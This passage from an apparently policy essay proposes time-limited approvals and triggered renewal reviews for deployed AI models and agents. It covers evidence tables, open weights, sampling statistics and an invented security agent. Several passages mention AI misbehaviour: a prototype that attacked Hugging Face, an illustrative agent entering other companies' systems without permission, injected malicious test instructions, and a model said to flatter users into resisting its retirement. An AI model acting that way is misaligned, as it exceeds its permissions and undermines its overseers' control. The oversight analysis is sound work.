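Narrow approvals fit the evidence best but require many more reviews. ARC suggests a way to share the work, because it separates tests of the AI model, an independent assessment of the complete robot, and the site's permission for a task. For a frontier model, one assessment of the model could serve thousands of deployments, and each deployment would need evidence only about its own setting. The approval term would apply to each use. A separate assessment of the developer would cover internal use and shared safeguards.

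### How long a term should last

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of language models' capabilities. The lead on that index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A seven-week renewal term would leave almost no time to gather evidence, but models stay in use long after they lose the lead.

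| Model and where people use it | Available from | Withdrawal | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT | 9 July 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 5½ months |
| GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT | April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | Just under 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in GitHub Copilot | February 2026 at the earliest | 1 September 2026 (planned) | Under 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's API | 5 February 2026 | Not before 5 February 2027 | At least 12 months |
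| GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, through OpenAI's API | March 2026 | 1 April 2027 (planned) | About 12 months |

The ChatGPT dates come from MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026) and from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of OpenAI's announcements. For Claude Opus 4.6, the release date comes from Google Cloud and the earliest retirement date from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. GitHub (2026) reports the model's planned removal from Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant.

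Suppose a review body collects 16 weeks of records on GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and needs another ten weeks to assess them. Its finding would arrive in week 26, but the model is due to leave ChatGPT after 24 weeks. Attaching the approval term to the service rather than to the model avoids this problem, because the approval continues when the developer changes the model, as long as the new version passes a triggered review.

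The right length for an authorisation depends on how much harm the service could do, how much evidence already exists, and how long outcomes take to appear. Srivastava's illustrative range of 90 days to a year seems reasonable, with the shorter term for a new agent that can act without asking and the longer one for an established service. The same method has a useful rule that an authorisation can't outlast the evidence it depends on. For example, if the only test of a triage assistant on children expires in June, its approval for use with children must end by then too.

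### Which changes should trigger a review

Developers often change a model without changing its name. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give more natural and better structured answers, The Decoder reported. In October, it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for only some ChatGPT users, according to Releasebot. Shorter answers might leave out a warning when a user asks about chest pain, though they are harmless for recipes.

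The system around a model can also change while the model stays the same. In November, OpenAI offered healthcare versions of existing models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence. A test without that index would provide little evidence of how well the model uses it.

Srivastava proposes a table that lists which components each piece of evidence depends on, and how strongly. When a component changes, the table shows how that affects the evidence.

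| How strongly the evidence depends on the component | Tiny change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Hardly at all | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that the evidence can support the existing approval until a deadline, but nobody may use it for a new decision until somebody repeats the test. If a supplier replaced the model in the triage assistant, its earlier accuracy results would become invalid, but the results of a test of whether nurses can switch it off might still hold.

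Srivastava describes these settings as illustrative. They also leave a loophole if the developer decides what counts as minor. A review body could close it by listing changes that always trigger a review:

- a new or retrained model
- new tools, permissions or sources of information
- a weaker or missing safeguard
- a new purpose or group of users
- a serious incident, or several similar near misses
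- a dangerous capability that earlier tests missed

The body should also compare each update with the version it last reviewed, rather than with the previous update, so that it catches small changes that add up.

Eide and Holt would go further, automatically suspending a robot's permission after a minor injury or near miss and revoking it after an injury that needs treatment. Automatic suspension is fast and hard to evade, but it could discourage reporting. A nurse who relies on the triage assistant might not report a near miss if doing so would switch the assistant off that night. For near misses, a quick review without automatic suspension seems safer.

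### Open weights and internal use

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't delete or update those copies, or see what people do with them. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards.

An authority could still stop a hospital or a cloud company from offering an open-weight model, but it couldn't stop a group from running the model in private. The most important decision about an open-weight model is whether to release it, because no later review can reverse the release.

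Open models also limit what an authority can achieve by withdrawing a closed one. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If that lag continues, open models with similar overall scores will have been available for about eight months when a closed model's first one-year approval ends. Withdrawing the closed model would still protect its users, but the capability would remain available elsewhere. The lag could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill.

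Reviews of internal use also have to begin before release. OpenAI spent weeks testing the safeguards on GPT-5.6 before it began a limited preview on 26 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The model reached ChatGPT two weeks later. An approval that started with the public launch would not have covered the testing, the preview or the unreleased prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

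A developer could instead register each substantial internal use, such as writing code or running security tests, and get a short approval for each. The reviewers would need access to staff and to tamper-proof logs.

Srivastava proposes that reviewers check every step an agent takes against a list of what it may do. The list covers its tools, the actions that need human approval, what it may remember and how far it may delegate to other agents. If reviewers find no violations in 60 complete runs, the true rate could still be as high as 6 percent. At that rate, a company running 1,200 agents would have about 70 violations if each agent did one job.

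### Which practitioners to survey

No group of practitioners sees everything, so a review of a frontier model needs several.

| Practitioners | What they can observe | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security teams | Unexpected network access, stolen credentials, attempts to misuse the system | Attacks that left no trace in their records |
| Software engineers | Faulty code, disguised changes, agents that exceed their instructions | Errors in code that nobody reads |
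| Clinicians | Bad advice, cases in which they overrule the system | Patients who go home and deteriorate |
| The developer's safety staff | Failed tests, internal incidents, safeguards that the company weakened | What happens at customers' sites |

The developer's safety staff may know the most but also risk the most by speaking, as the dismissals at OpenAI suggest. Reviewers should interview them privately and compare their answers with the logs.

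Surveys should ask about specific failures. Answers to "Would you keep this model?" can't distinguish a useful assistant from a manipulative one, because people can be fond of a system that is bad for them. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o after some paying users asked for more time to move to another model. VentureBeat quoted a critic who thought the campaign to keep GPT-4o was evidence of a fault. He thought the model flattered users and mirrored their emotions so well that they resisted its retirement.

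Reviewers should also test which of the system's errors practitioners can catch. Srivastava would count human oversight as a safeguard only after a test with planted errors and a realistic workload. For the triage assistant, reviewers could add wrong rankings to practice cases and count how many the nurses correct. If the nurses can't overrule the assistant, the safeguard fails however many errors they notice.

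### What a clean record can't show

A clean record says little about very rare disasters. Suppose a model either never causes a catastrophe or causes one in every 10 million uses on average, and reviewers think there is a 10 percent chance that it is the dangerous kind. They then see a million uses without a catastrophe. Even the dangerous kind would produce such a record about 90.5 percent of the time. The chance that the model is dangerous falls only to

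(0.1 × 0.905) / (0.1 × 0.905 + 0.9 × 1) = 9.1 percent.

The record provides even less evidence about capabilities that nobody has used. If no user has asked a model to help design a virus, the logs don't show whether it could. A new tool or a more skilled attacker could reveal the capability the following week.

Reviewers therefore need tests of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards off, and serious attempts to defeat the safeguards when they are on. Srivastava would also require at least one severe but plausible scenario for every harm that could be serious or irreversible, and a low average loss couldn't replace that scenario. The developer of a dangerous system would need a proven safeguard that blocks the path to harm. Giving the system to only 5 percent of users wouldn't be enough.

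Combined safeguards can look stronger than the evidence supports if reviewers assume that they fail independently. If one safeguard fails 10 percent of the time and another fails 20 percent, both would fail 2 percent of the time if their failures were independent, but they could both fail 10 percent of the time if the same trick defeats them.

Small tests cause a similar problem. In another of Srivastava's invented examples, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The measured rate is 24 times lower with the safeguard, but after a cautious allowance for chance, the results support only about a 2.4-fold improvement.

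### An illustration of one review

In this invented example, a developer sells an agent that finds and repairs security flaws in its customers' software. A national regulator approves the service for one year, and a standing review body assesses it.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The approval begins. The agent may work only on customers' own systems |
| 20 May | The developer replaces the model, which triggers a review. The body repeats the tests that depend on the model |
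| 3 August | A customer's security team reports that the agent scanned another company's server. The developer adds a network filter outside the model, and the body tests it |
| 1 September | The renewal review begins |
| 15 October | The body sends a draft finding to the developer and the regulator |
| 29 October | The developer replies |
| 16 November | The body publishes its finding and the reply |
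| 1 December | The regulator decides |
| 31 December | The approval ends unless the regulator has renewed it |

The agent has completed 40,000 jobs between the change of model and the new filter. Reviewers read a random sample of 1,200 and find six in which the agent entered a system without permission. That suggests about 200 violations in all, compared with the 12 that customers had reported. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 440.

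The body then hides 300 malicious instructions in test code. The new filter blocks every attempt to reach another network, which is evidence that it fails less than 1 percent of the time against attacks of that kind. But in 9 of 50 simulations, the agent's repairs stop equipment at a power station. A security analyst says in the survey that three customers let the agent run unattended overnight, and the body confirms this from the logs.

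In its draft, the body finds the agent fit for ordinary software while the filter is on, and unfit for industrial equipment. It finds insufficient evidence to judge unattended use. The developer replies that two of the six violations happened because customers had chosen the wrong settings. The reviewers check, agree, and lower their estimate to about 130. They reject the developer's request to remove the power station result, but withhold the technical details for 90 days while the developer works on a fix.

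The regulator has four options.

| Outcome | When it would fit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The service is fit for every approved use | Nothing changes for another term |
| Renew with conditions | Every use is acceptable if the developer adds or keeps a safeguard | All uses continue with that safeguard |
| Restrict | Some uses are unfit or lack evidence | Those uses stop and the others continue |
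| Withdraw | The main use is unfit and no safeguard reduces the risk enough | The service ends, at once if the danger is urgent |

Here the regulator restricts the approval. It renews it for nine months for ordinary software, keeps the filter compulsory, and stops industrial and unattended use. It could have followed the finding less closely, but it would have had to explain why in public. If the review body had been late through no fault of the developer, the rules could have allowed one 60-day extension so that customers didn't lose the service because of a backlog.

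### The published schemes

Parts of this procedure appear in R-BED (Srivastava's method), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, and in ARC.

| | R-BED | AI Deployment Authorisation | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | A configured system | One deployment in one jurisdiction | One robot, task and site |
| When it ends | On a set date, or after a change that undermines the evidence | On the certificate's expiry date, or on revocation | When performance falls below set limits |
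| Possible decisions | Deploy, restrict, escalate, remediate or stop | Approve, approve with conditions or deny | Provisional, earned, suspended or revoked |
| Who decides | An authority that the organisation names | A certifying authority | The site's operator and a named person |
| Evidence that it works | None yet | None yet | None yet |

R-BED has the most detailed rules for handling evidence. In R-BED, "escalate" means passing the decision to a higher authority, and "remediate" means the operator must fix and retest the system before extending its use. But an organisation could follow all eight of R-BED's authorisation rules and still use poor tests. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules check the record and don't prove the system is safe.

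*AI Deployment Authorisation* scores each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with its intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk settings, every score must reach its threshold, so accuracy can't make up for a missing off switch. If each threshold is 60, a system that scores 90, 85, 80, 95 and 40 fails, even though its average is 78.

The paper defines risk in this formula as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet a system passes if its risk score is high enough. The rule makes sense only if a higher score means lower risk, but the paper doesn't define how to convert risk into such a score. It also predicts that whoever controls certification will earn "economic rents", which would give the certifier a reason to keep its customers happy.

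Useful thresholds are hard to set. In one example from ARC, a robot earns permission after 400 supervised hours if people have to intervene at most 0.25 times per 100 hours, or once in total. But even with no interventions, 400 hours would only show that the true rate is probably below 0.75 per 100 hours. Supporting the 0.25 limit would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as proposals that need testing.

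### Should anyone adopt it?

The main argument for renewal reviews is that a deadline puts the burden of proof on the developer, which usually holds the evidence. Practitioners also know when someone will read their complaints, and the authority deciding on renewal has to respond to published findings.

Developers already set end dates for frontier models, for their own reasons. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. A renewal review would add an independent safety judgement to a process that customers already have to plan for. Developers retire a model when they have a replacement ready, but an outside authority might refuse renewal when there is none.

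The pace of model releases is a serious objection to renewal reviews. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* counted six model releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in under a year. Reviewing the service and reusing evidence that still holds would help, but every major new model would need fresh tests. If those tests take months, either the developer waits or the public uses an unreviewed model. Such a wait would be reasonable for an agent that can attack other computers but excessive for a writing tool.

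Assessors are also scarce. If each review takes a team six weeks, one team can complete about eight a year, so reviewing 2,000 deployments annually would require 250 teams. Limiting reviews to the 200 riskiest would reduce that to 25. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria for which systems need independent review, such as the severity and reversibility of possible harm. That would keep reviewers from choosing the risks that interest them, but it would leave many systems with no independent check.

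A rating might make people too confident. A hospital could read "fit for use" and stop checking its AI assistant's rankings. The rating body can publish the limits of each finding and use "insufficient evidence" freely, but busy readers may read only the rating itself. The wording should name the use, as in "fit for adults under 75 with a nurse deciding", even if that makes the rating less useful for advertising. For catastrophic risks, publishing a short list of the tests the model passed and failed would be more honest than calling it "safe".

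Publishing a weakness can help attackers exploit it. The review body can publish the result at once and the method after the developer fixes the weakness, as software security researchers often do. Developers might call any embarrassing result a security problem, so the review body should decide what to withhold, and each redaction should have an expiry date.

Withdrawal also disrupts people's work. When Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, users complained in the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* that the new version was worse at writing humour, and one developer's app kept timing out. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they are studying. It normally gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal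 compliance requires less.

An authority could give similar notice when the danger isn't urgent, or restrict the system to the uses that still seem safe. It should also consider what users will do without the system. If a hospital has to replace a triage assistant that has a well-documented fault, the replacement may have faults that nobody has found yet. The authority should therefore compare the alternatives before withdrawing the assistant, but the possibility of unknown faults is a weak reason to keep one that misses heart attacks.

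### Testing, monitoring and liability

Other safeguards work at different times, so the case for renewal reviews depends on which harms the others would miss.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Where it works best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Before anyone relies on the system | Severe or irreversible harm | It can't fully predict how people will use the system |
| Continuous monitoring | Within minutes of a warning sign | Known failures that software can measure | It misses failures that nobody thought to measure |
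| Liability | After harm | Victims who can identify the cause | Some victims never learn the cause, and some harms exceed what a company can pay |
| Renewal review | On a set date or after a trigger | Scattered errors, gradual changes and unapproved uses | It is too slow for sudden harm |

Only testing before release can stop a developer from publishing dangerous weights. Monitoring is the best response when an agent suddenly contacts thousands of unfamiliar servers. A renewal review would come too late in both cases, but it could reveal that a system has slowly spread to uses nobody tested.

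Liability does not require a permanent institution and gives companies a reason to find problems themselves, but it works poorly for very large harms. A company with $50 billion in assets that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of the cost, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the damage.

A renewal system could strengthen or weaken liability. *AI Deployment Authorisation* presents its certificate as proof that an operator took due care. If courts accepted that without question, a company could hide a fault from reviewers, pass, and then use the certificate to defend itself against claims from the people it harmed. Courts could instead treat the certificate as one piece of evidence, and give it no weight if the company had withheld records or used the system outside the approved conditions.
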